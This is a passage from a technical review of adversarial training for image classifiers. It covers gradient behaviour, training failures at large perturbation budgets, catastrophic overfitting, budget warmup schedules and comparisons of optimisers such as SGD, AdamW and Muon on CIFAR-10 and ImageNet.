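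For smooth networks, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the gradients of the adversarial loss at two sets of weights:

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε · L_θx

The constant L_θθ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and L_θx limits how fast it changes with the input. The factor 2ε in the second term is the greatest distance between two permitted perturbations. In ordinary training, ε is zero and only the first term remains, so nearby weights have similar gradients. In adversarial training, the second term does not shrink as the two sets of weights get closer.

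The one-weight example reaches this limit. Its gradient at θ = 0 is x/2, so L_θx is 1/2 there and the limit is 2ε × 1/2 = ε, which equals the jump. For networks with ReLUs, the limit includes further constants to account for the kinks in the network itself.

A second theorem concerns the size of the gradient late in training, with a constant step size chosen to suit the number of steps. For γ above 2 (here just a multiplier, unrelated to the margin), the probability that the gradient is larger than γ · ε · L_θx is less than

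4 / (γ − 2)²

The paper gives the denominator as γ² − 2γ + 4, but its proof leads to γ² − 4γ + 4, or (γ − 2)². For γ = 10, the probability is at most about 6%. If ε doubles, a gradient of the same size corresponds to γ = 5, and the bound rises to about 44%. With ε = 0, the gradients must vanish as training continues.

Liu and colleagues conclude that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training. The theorem allows large gradients but doesn't prove that they occur. They do occur in the one-weight example. With ε = 1.2 and a step size of 0.5, a θ just above zero jumps to about −0.55, then moves back by about 0.05 per step until it passes zero and jumps again.

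### Gradients and curvature in real networks

Liu and colleagues tested whether networks behave this way by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets (ε) from zero to 8/255. In the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, the weights moved less from their starting values, and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, gradients were almost zero with ordinary training (ε = 0) but grew with ε, which suggests that the weights were still oscillating at larger budgets.

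Larger budgets also led to sharper minima, where the loss curves more steeply around the final weights. To test whether abrupt changes in the attacks were responsible, the researchers moved the weights a short way in opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two resulting networks. Along random directions, the attacks barely changed. Along the direction of greatest curvature, they became much less similar and robust error rose sharply, as the theory predicts.

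Studies disagree on whether adversarial training leads to sharper minima. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness in four types of network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η, the point above which gradient descent may stop lowering the loss, and stayed near it. In adversarial training, it rose at first but then gradually fell well below that level. Adversarial training therefore ended in flatter regions than ordinary training at the same step size, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. But Feng and Paudice computed each update from the full training set and used squared error, whereas Liu and colleagues used small batches and cross-entropy. Sharper minima may therefore not be a general result of large budgets.

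Networks can also become constant classifiers through dead neurons. A ReLU that outputs zero for every image is dead, and no attack can change its output, so adversarial training tends to favour such units. If every unit in a layer dies, the network gives the same output for all images. The dead layer also blocks gradients to earlier layers, so training can't recover. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens when the network is narrow and ε is large.

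On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, the narrowest networks failed to train when the budget was fixed but trained well when it rose gradually. Robust weights therefore existed for these networks, but training with a fixed budget failed to find them. This is clearer evidence of an optimisation failure than the CIFAR-10 measurements, which stop at a budget where training still works.

### Where training stalls

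Shaeiri and colleagues looked for the budget at which training from random weights fails. On MNIST, the adversarial training loss barely fell when ε was above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference. They also report that training stalls on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, such as 16/255 and 32/255.

A robust classifier does exist above the MNIST threshold. Training with a perturbation budget of 0.4 succeeded when it started from the weights of a network trained at 0.3, and the resulting network had 90% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack at 0.4.

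They then measured the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. For small budgets, this loss was convex, so gradient descent could follow it downhill. As the budget grew, the loss became non-convex, which fits the view that good weights exist but are hard to reach from a random start.

However, the threshold for a given dataset can vary, and it seems to depend heavily on the network and the training settings. Liu and colleagues trained a standard-width network on MNIST from random weights at a fixed budget of 0.4, above Shaeiri and colleagues' threshold. It reached 91.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 80.4% under Square Attack. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one in Shaeiri and colleagues' main experiments. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' network trained successfully at a fixed budget of 16/255 and failed only at 24/255.

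### Apparent success at impossible budgets

Shaeiri and colleagues could even train at a budget of 0.5 on MNIST when they started from the network trained at 0.3. The resulting network had 80% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training. Its true robust accuracy must be lower, because at 0.5 the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square.

Stronger attacks revealed the problem. Accuracy fell to 30% with 1,000 smaller PGD steps, and to between 14% and 20% with 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign. The same attacks hardly affected the network trained at 0.4, so its robustness appears genuine.

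The attack failed on the trained network, but the network was not robust. Shaeiri and colleagues then repeated the training with more, smaller attack steps. The training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and test accuracy under this stronger attack was 30%. They believe that a sufficiently accurate attack would make training at a perturbation budget of 0.5 impossible.

One could have detected the weak attack from the loss alone. Within the budget, every image can be turned into the same grey square, and the network must give that square the same class probabilities whichever image it came from. With ten roughly equal classes, the average worst-case loss is therefore at least about ln 10, or 2.30. Even the improved attack reached a loss of only 1.2, about half of that.

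### Catastrophic overfitting

A weak attack can also ruin training at the usual budget. Some methods save computation by replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step. Training can then go well for many epochs before robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly disappears, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, although the network still withstood the FGSM attack used in training. Checkpoints saved 100 batches apart showed what changed:

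| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The last row shows that the single-step attack no longer produced harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Three-step PGD was too weak a test to reveal the collapse, since accuracy under it rose to 86%.

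Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely affects the training loss. To test this, Pan moved step by step from a running average of the weights, which remained robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% of its starting value. The loss therefore gave gradient descent almost no signal to reverse the drift.

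Among the images that the model initially classified robustly, about 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these early failures tended to have smaller logit margins. The images failed in a similar order in a second training run, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two runs.

Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, which is milder and occurs even with multi-step attacks. Clean accuracy distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from getting stuck at a constant classifier. *SORA* (2026) compares four fast training methods on CIFAR-10 at different budgets. Except in the last column, the figures are accuracies under ten-step PGD.

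| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 83.9 |
| MultiGrad | 66.5 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| N-FGSM | 66.4 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 61.2 |
| SORA | 66.9 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 27.1 | 67.7 |

At 16/255, MultiGrad had no robustness left but still classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 10% for a constant classifier. N-FGSM and SORA kept robust accuracy above 25% at the same budget, which is further evidence that this budget isn't a general limit for CIFAR-10.

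The reason single-step training is so vulnerable is less clear. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that FGSM explores too few directions, so the network learns to recognise the attack's pattern as a trigger for the right answer. PGD would prevent this by exploring more directions. As evidence, the paper reports that predictions for attacked images of the same class are less consistent in a PGD-trained network than in an FGSM-trained one. But the perturbations themselves were less alike under FGSM than under PGD, which is hard to reconcile with FGSM exploring fewer directions.

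### Do margin-based losses help?

The two-input example suggests that the answer depends on how a method uses the margin. With ε = 0.8, the fragile input (x = 0.5) kept θ at zero. Reducing that input's budget to 0.4 changes its left slope from −0.15 to 0.05, so both inputs push θ in the right direction. Methods that reduce the budget for fragile images should therefore make training at large budgets easier.

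Giving fragile examples more weight should have the opposite effect. In this example, training gets stuck once ε reaches the weighted average of the inputs, which is 0.75 with equal weights but 0.625 if the fragile input has three quarters of the weight. GAIRAT and MAIL start with equal weights, which may help them through the early phase, when networks are most likely to get stuck.

MMA training supports the first prediction, since it still worked with the margin capped at 32/255. But avoiding collapse did not make MMA more robust to large perturbations. In Ding and colleagues' own PGD tests at 16/255, it was less robust than standard adversarial training at a fixed 16/255, though much more accurate on clean images.

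The evidence on reweighting is less direct. When Kanai and colleagues tested larger budgets, they used networks trained for 8/255, so the results don't show whether MART, GAIRAT, MAIL or SOVR makes training at a larger budget more or less likely to fail.

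## What makes training at large budgets work?

Training on full-strength attacks from the first update can keep a network from learning anything. Two remedies are to raise the perturbation budget gradually and to start from a network that already withstands a smaller budget. When the budget is large enough to change what a picture shows, the trainer can also stop requiring the network to always give the original label.

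### Raising the budget gradually

Budget warmup starts training with a small perturbation budget and raises it over time, following one schedule for all images instead of setting a separate budget for each. Liu and colleagues define two such schedules, where d is the current epoch and D is the length of the warmup:

- linear: ε = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D
- cosine: ε = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · (1 − cos(πd/D)) / 2

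A warmup from 0 to 16/255 gives these budgets:

| Share of the warmup completed | Linear | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4/255 | 2.3/255 |
| Half | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Three quarters | 12/255 | 13.7/255 |
| All | 16/255 | 16/255 |

The cosine schedule keeps the budget low for longer at the start and catches up in the middle.

Both schedules also cap the budget at the target. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set ε_max to 16/255 but the target to 8/255, so the budget rose for the first half of the schedule and then stayed at 8/255. The table gives error rates rather than accuracies. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and here it uses cross-entropy loss and 100 steps. VGG is an older network design without shortcut connections.

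| Network and target budget | Schedule | Clean error | PGD | AutoPGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network, 0.4 | Fixed | 1.6 | 8.6 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| | Cosine | 1.1 | 6.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| | Linear | 1.1 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | Fixed | 28.3 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 54.4 |
| | Linear | 23.6 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | Fixed | 18.6 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 50.6 |
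| | Cosine | 18.4 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 49.6 |
| | Linear | 18.6 | 53.5 | 55.7 | 49.7 |

On MNIST, warmup reduced the error under PGD and Square Attack by two to three points. The gain under AutoPGD was smaller than the variation between runs. With ResNet-18, the linear schedule reduced the AutoPGD error by 1.6 points and left clean error unchanged. With VGG, it made clean error much lower but barely reduced the error under attack.

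### Why a gentler learning rate is not a substitute

Many networks train better if the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first few epochs. Liu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a fixed budget of 0.4, raising the learning rate over ten epochs. At a final rate of 0.0001, the network was less robust than with budget warmup. At three and ten times that rate, results varied widely and some runs failed to converge. Budget warmup worked over a broader range of learning rates, speeding up training when the rate was low and preventing divergence when it was high.

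The one-weight example from the discussion of constant classifiers suggests a reason. At ε = 0.99, the slope that should move θ away from zero is only 0.005, so a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.5 take θ from 0 to −0.25. Raising the learning rate gradually over those steps halves the distance, because it shortens the steps without making the slope steeper. Raising ε from 0 to 0.99 over the same hundred steps takes θ to about −4.9, because the slope starts at 0.5. Learning-rate warmup also doesn't shrink the jumps in the gradient, because their size depends on ε.

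### Restarts and combined predictions

Liu and colleagues' full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, runs the schedule several times. On CIFAR-10, they divided 200 epochs into three periods and reset both the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. They saved the network at the end of each period and combined the predictions of all three. These are the error rates for ResNet-18:

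| Budget | Restarts, three networks | Clean error | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 18.6 | 57.3 |
| Linear warmup | No | 18.6 | 55.7 |
| Fixed | Yes | 21.0 | 50.3 |
| Linear warmup | Yes | 20.3 | 49.7 |

The full method reduced the error under attack by 7.5 points. Resetting the learning rate and combining the networks' predictions reduced it by 7.0 points with a fixed budget, and warmup contributed the other 0.6 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The experiment doesn't separate the effect of combining networks from that of the resets, which also leave less time for robust overfitting within each period. The method adds no training time, but each prediction requires running three networks instead of one.

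### Why another study found no effect

Pang and colleagues also tested budget warmup on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255, and it made almost no difference. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5% without warmup and 48.4%, 48.2% and 48.5% with warmups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs. Clean accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points. Learning-rate warmup did no better, with AutoAttack accuracy of 48.1% to 48.4%.

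The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Length of the warmup.** Pang and colleagues raised the budget over at most 20 of 110 epochs. In Liu and colleagues' runs without restarts, the schedule appears to cover all 200 epochs, which puts the end of the rise at epoch 100.
- **Choice of checkpoint.** Pang and colleagues kept the network with the best accuracy under PGD. Liu and colleagues reported the last one, after a long period in which robust overfitting could set in.
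- **Size of the network.** Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 was half the usual width, and on MNIST the narrowest networks needed warmup most.

The choice of checkpoint probably matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues' fixed-budget network reached 42.7% accuracy under AutoPGD, well below the 48.5% that Pang and colleagues measured under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Warmup raised the fixed-budget network's accuracy to 44.3%. A long warmup leaves fewer epochs at the full budget, so it may have reduced overfitting that early stopping would also have prevented, though neither study tested this.

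Ordinary training from scratch already works at a budget of 8/255. Ding and colleagues also tried increasing the budget linearly during training, but this helped only at 24/255, where their fixed-budget training had collapsed.

### When 8/255 is already too large

The same budget can cause failure in fine-tuning, which adapts a network trained on a large, general dataset to a more specialised one. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six networks on five datasets, starting from weights learned without adversarial training. With a fixed budget of 8/255, most of the resulting networks were close to useless.

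The proposed remedy keeps the budget at zero for 12 epochs, raises it linearly until epoch 37, and then holds it at the target until epoch 50. In the table, Swin is a transformer, ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and the attack is AutoPGD with ten steps.

| Network and task | Clean accuracy, fixed → scheduled | Robust accuracy, fixed → scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, car models | 13.2 → 78.0 | 5.6 → 23.5 |
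| ConvNeXt, bird species | 5.0 → 80.7 | 2.3 → 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, everyday objects | 53.6 → 67.6 | 26.8 → 23.0 |

Clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, and robust accuracy rose in nearly all of them. The third row shows one of the exceptions in robust accuracy.

With a fixed perturbation budget, the networks took a long time to begin learning the new task. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy began to rise after about 10 epochs on everyday objects, 25 on cars and more than 30 on aircraft. Networks with longer delays performed worse at the end of training.

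Starting with a small budget and raising it gradually both matter. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from zero to the full budget, accuracy fell back to its starting level and didn't recover unless the switch came very early. Drawing a random budget for each epoch also failed on most datasets, presumably because some large budgets came too soon.

The schedule was less useful for networks that had been adversarially pretrained. For a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned on aircraft at 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0% but reduced robust accuracy from 48.0% to 36.5%. These networks could already withstand attacks, so a period of gentle training mostly eroded their robustness.

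Warmup doesn't help on every task. *FrameShield* (2025), a method for detecting unusual events in video, became unstable when trained at budgets of just 1/255 or 2/255. Raising the budget linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255 gave no significant improvement.

### Starting from a smaller budget

Shaeiri and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, which takes a network trained at a small budget and continues training at a larger one for five epochs. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, using 200-step PGD:

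| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Five epochs of training at 16/255 raised accuracy at that budget from 18% to 32% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 points. Moving straight to 32/255 produced a network that misclassified two thirds of the clean images.

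Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work, so the benefit comes from the robustness of the initial weights. Shaeiri and colleagues found that the loss was close to convex along the straight line from the robust initial weights to the final ones, but not when training started from random weights. The loss at the original, smaller budget also stayed low along this line. Training therefore seems to search only among weights that are already robust to small alterations, which would explain why five epochs are enough.

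Another approach is to raise the budget from zero in small steps. On MNIST, adding 0.01 per epoch gave 91% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, about the same as continuing from a network trained at 0.3. But on CIFAR-10, none of the linear or exponential schedules tested worked well.

The 32% figure has two weaknesses. The comparison is with a network that was not trained on attacks of 16/255, and PGD was the only attack used to test accuracy. Shaeiri and colleagues did not run stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 because accuracy was already low, although a stronger attack could have lowered it further.

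*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) provides the missing comparison with ResNet-18. It uses AutoAttack at 8/255 and GAMA, a strong 100-step version of PGD, at 16/255.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 15.8 |
| Standard, 16/255 from scratch | 64.9 | 46.2 | 26.7 |
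| Standard, 8/255 then 16/255 | 72.0 | 48.8 | 23.0 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.4 | 19.3 |
| TRADES, 16/255 from scratch | 75.3 | 35.1 | 10.1 |

Standard training from random weights didn't fail at 16/255. Its robust accuracy at that budget was 3.7 points higher than that of training that began at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower. At 16/255, starting with the smaller budget therefore mainly gives a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

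Training with TRADES at a budget of 16/255, by contrast, produced a network that was less robust at 16/255 than one trained at 8/255. A weak training attack may be part of the reason, since Addepalli and colleagues found that attacks based on KL divergence, which TRADES uses, are weaker than those based on cross-entropy.

### When the attack changes what a person sees

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the conflict that Balaji and colleagues described at 8/255. Standard adversarial training uses the original label even when an attack has made a frog look partly like a deer, which happens more often at 16/255.

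Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), takes its name from the "oracle", the label a person would give the altered image. It builds on TRADES with AWP, the method that also attacks the network's weights. For a maximum budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

1. The budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises linearly to reach 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, the network learns to give the altered image the same prediction as the clean one.
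3. After that, half of the updates use attacks that may change what the picture shows. The network's target is a mixture of its clean prediction and its prediction for a strongly altered version of the image.
4. The other half use attacks designed to leave the picture's appearance intact. These raise cross-entropy minus a penalty called LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing a network's internal representations of them.

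Suppose the network assigns a clean image of a frog 90% probability for "frog" and 10% for "deer", and assigns the strongly altered version 20% and 80%. By the end of training, the clean prediction has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture. The target for "frog" is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76, so the network may become somewhat less certain as the frog starts to resemble a deer.

All robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

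| Network | Method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES with AWP | 80.5 | 49.9 | 19.2 |
| | OA-AT | 80.2 | 50.9 | 22.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.4 | 56.2 | 23.1 |
| | OA-AT | 85.3 | 58.0 | 26.6 |

OA-AT gained about three points at 16/255 and one to two points at 8/255, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with the wide network, it gained three points on clean images and about one at 16/255.

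Much of this improvement comes from the rising budget rather than from the oracle. Addepalli and colleagues removed both the mixed targets and the LPIPS penalty, then fixed the budget as well. The robust accuracies here are under GAMA, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, no alignment | 71.6 | 47.6 | 25.9 |
| Rising budget, no alignment | 77.2 | 50.5 | 24.9 |
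| Rising budget with alignment | 80.2 | 51.4 | 22.7 |

The rising budget raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points and accuracy at 8/255 by 2.9 points, but lowered accuracy at 16/255 by one point. Alignment added another 3.1 and 0.9 points to the first two figures but lowered the third by 2.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the rising budget improved all three figures, with a gain of 1.3 points at 16/255. This is the most direct evidence that budget warmup helps at large budgets. The budget here rises over most of training instead of a few early epochs.

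Addepalli and colleagues would not count the 2.2 points as a real loss. A network that answers "deer" when a person would too is behaving correctly, but its answer counts as an error under GAMA and AutoAttack. At 16/255 they therefore prefer Square Attack and RayS, two gradient-free attacks that seldom make a picture resemble another class. Alignment still lowered accuracy under Square Attack by 0.9 points.

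Human judgements would strengthen their case. They assumed that gradient attacks on a robust network change what people see, and used the network's prediction in place of a person's. They also treated every alteration up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as harmless, but a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some attacks within that budget change what people see.

### Later results at 16/255

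More recent work at this budget has focused on single-step attacks, which reduce the compute needed for training but risk catastrophic overfitting as their main danger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. Its method, lᵖ-FGSM, limits the attack step with a different norm and adds no random noise.

| Method, trained at 16/255 | Clean | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
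|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.6 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 52.9 | 22.5 |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 58.4 | 25.9 |

The best of these is almost as robust as OA-AT on WideResNet-34-10, but its clean accuracy is 27 points lower. The robustness figures for *SORA* at this budget come only from ten-step PGD, which is a serious limitation for single-step methods. For example, at 8/255, lᵖ-FGSM scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

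At 32/255, the best result in these studies is still Shaeiri and colleagues' 16% under PGD. Addepalli and colleagues argue that robustness at that budget has no practical relevance, because the changes are plainly visible and often alter the image's true class.

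## How much does the optimiser change robust accuracy?

The loss and the attack determine the gradient, and the optimiser turns that gradient into a change in the network's weights. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. In the best-known comparison on CIFAR-10, switching to the popular alternatives Adam or AdamW lowered robust accuracy by four to six points, which is more than most new losses add. But each optimiser needs its own settings, and few comparisons tune them equally well.

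### Four update rules

In the formulas below, g is the gradient of the adversarial loss on one batch with respect to the weights θ, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

SGD with momentum keeps a fading sum of past gradients, v, and moves the weights along it:

v ← μv + g + λθ

θ ← θ − ηv

The constant μ is usually 0.9, so each gradient's influence fades by a tenth at every update.

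Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and another of its square, s:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√s + 10⁻⁸)

Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) It does this separately for every weight, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Weight decay in Adam is part of g, so the division rescales it too. AdamW avoids this by shrinking the weights directly:

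θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m / (√s + 10⁻⁸)

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, W, with a gradient matrix G:

M ← μM + G

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

Here U is M with all its singular values set to 1. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs in different perpendicular directions, so Muon changes the layer by the same amount in each of them. Computing U exactly would be slow. Muon instead divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result X, and repeats the following step a few times:

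X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each repetition moves the singular values closer to 1.

As an example of the difference, suppose a layer has four weights and no weight decay, and its first gradient has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3).

| Optimiser | Amount subtracted, divided by η | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 and 2 |
| Adam or AdamW | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

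Muon's approximation starts from singular values of 0.89 and 0.45, and three repetitions bring them to 1.00 and 0.95.

If the gradient were 100 times larger, SGD's first step would be 100 times larger, but the other optimisers' first steps would stay the same. The same learning rate therefore has a different effect on each optimiser, so using one value for all of them does not compare them fairly.

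### SGD against Adam on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues trained two networks with several optimisers at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Network | Optimiser | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD with momentum | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| | Adam | 83.2 | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| | AdamW | 81.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | SGD with momentum | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| | Adam | 81.0 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
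| | AdamW | 80.7 | 50.3 | 45.8 |

On ResNet-18, Adam scored 4.5 points lower than SGD with momentum under AutoAttack, and AdamW scored 6.1 points lower, although clean accuracy hardly changed. On the wide network, both also lost about five points of clean accuracy. Three other variants of SGD stayed within 0.6 points of SGD with momentum under AutoAttack.

However, Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate (0.0001) and one decay schedule for Adam and AdamW, so a poor choice of learning rate could explain some of the gap.

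Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, used 5,000 images held out from training to choose a learning rate for each optimiser. The search was smaller for adversarial training, which takes more compute than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, SGD with momentum had 45% accuracy under attack at 8/255, while RMSprop, a relative of Adam that also rescales each weight's gradient, had 34%.

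Khoury also averaged robust accuracy over a range of budgets and got 26% for SGD with momentum, 24% for plain SGD, 23% for Adam and 22% for RMSprop. For networks trained and tested with a limit on the Euclidean length of the alteration, the differences were smaller, with 50% for SGD with momentum and 49% for Adam.

SGD therefore kept its lead after some tuning, but this comparison has weaknesses. Khoury describes automatic learning-rate cuts only for the two versions of SGD, and these cuts usually matter a great deal. For the attacks, Khoury used PGD and one gradient-free method rather than AutoAttack. The 45% for SGD is also well below the 53.6% that Pang and colleagues measured under ten-step PGD.

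### Weight decay and other settings

Pang and colleagues found that settings many papers barely mention can matter as much as the optimiser. Of the 21 methods they surveyed, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3.

The table shows how several settings change the results of standard adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10. The baseline has a weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1. All figures are changes in percentage points.

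| Change | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | +0.1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | −0.2 | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| Batch size of 512 | +0.2 | −6.4 | – |
| Batch size of 512, learning rate of 0.4 | +0.4 | −1.1 | – |
| Labels softened by 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Stopping training attacks early | +2.2 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Lowering the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced accuracy under PGD by more than seven points but barely changed clean accuracy. For comparison, MART's original lead over standard training was 5.9 points under PGD, and SOVR's gain on the same wide network was 1.2 points under AutoAttack. A new loss can therefore look better simply because its designers chose a better weight decay than the baseline had.

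Smaller weight decay values also caused robust overfitting to begin sooner, but this did not fully explain their lower robustness. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate just before overfitting began, a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network.

They also varied weight decay with TRADES, which makes it possible to compare the effect of a setting with the effect of a loss. These are AutoAttack accuracies for WideResNet-34-10:

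| Loss | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| TRADES | 50.9 | 53.8 |

Switching from standard training to TRADES added 2.2 points of robust accuracy at the lower weight decay and 1.6 at the higher one. Raising the weight decay added 3.5 points to standard training and 2.9 to TRADES. Standard training with the higher weight decay beat TRADES with the lower one, which the original TRADES code used.

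### Did AdamW have enough weight decay?

Weight decay may also have distorted the comparison between SGD and AdamW, judging by the update rules. With AdamW, each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. With SGD, momentum makes the shrinkage about ten times as large, because the λθ term builds up in v.

With the settings Pang and colleagues used for SGD, this comes to 10 × 0.1 × 0.0005, or 0.05% per update. They list no separate weight decay for AdamW. If AdamW kept the default of 0.0005, each update shrank the weights by 0.0001 × 0.0005, or 0.000005%. Over an epoch of about 390 updates, the decay alone would shrink a weight by 18% with SGD but by 0.002% with AdamW.

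AdamW would then have trained with almost no weight decay. On the wide network, reducing SGD's weight decay to a fifth of its value lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points, and AdamW trailed SGD by 6.4 points. Much of AdamW's deficit could therefore come from its weight decay, although only a search over weight decay values for AdamW could confirm this.

The same calculation helps when comparing losses. The two groups that disagreed about MAIL used very different learning rates and weight decays, but their settings shrink the weights by similar amounts per update, 0.035% for Wang, Liu and colleagues and 0.05% for Kanai and colleagues.

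### Muon on convolutional networks and transformers

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, AdamW and Muon on networks of several sizes. Two of the networks, ViT-B and ViT-L, are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The others are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters.

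The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 100 epochs on attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. The ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, trained on a mixture of per-pixel attacks and attacks that limit the sum of all changes. The table gives accuracy under per-pixel attacks at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Network | SGD, best → last | AdamW, best → last | Muon, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 → 41.7 | 39.6 → 38.6 | 43.9 → 43.7 |
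| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1 → 37.2 | 42.5 → 41.4 | 46.7 → 43.8 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1 → 39.2 | 42.6 → 40.9 | 46.6 → 46.8 |
| ViT-B | 31.0 → 26.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 30.4 → 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 → 25.6 | 12.9 → 6.1 | 31.8 → 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.2 → 8.4 | 7.6 → 7.3 | 19.0 → 9.3 |

At the best checkpoint, Muon beat SGD in robust accuracy by 2.6 points on WideResNet-34-10 and by 5.5 points on the larger WideResNet-34-20. SGD was ahead on the other four networks. Muon beat AdamW on every network, by 4 to 19 points. Muon also had higher clean accuracy than SGD on WideResNet-34-10 (83.2% against 80.0%), but lower clean accuracy on ViT-B (60.7% against 64.7%).

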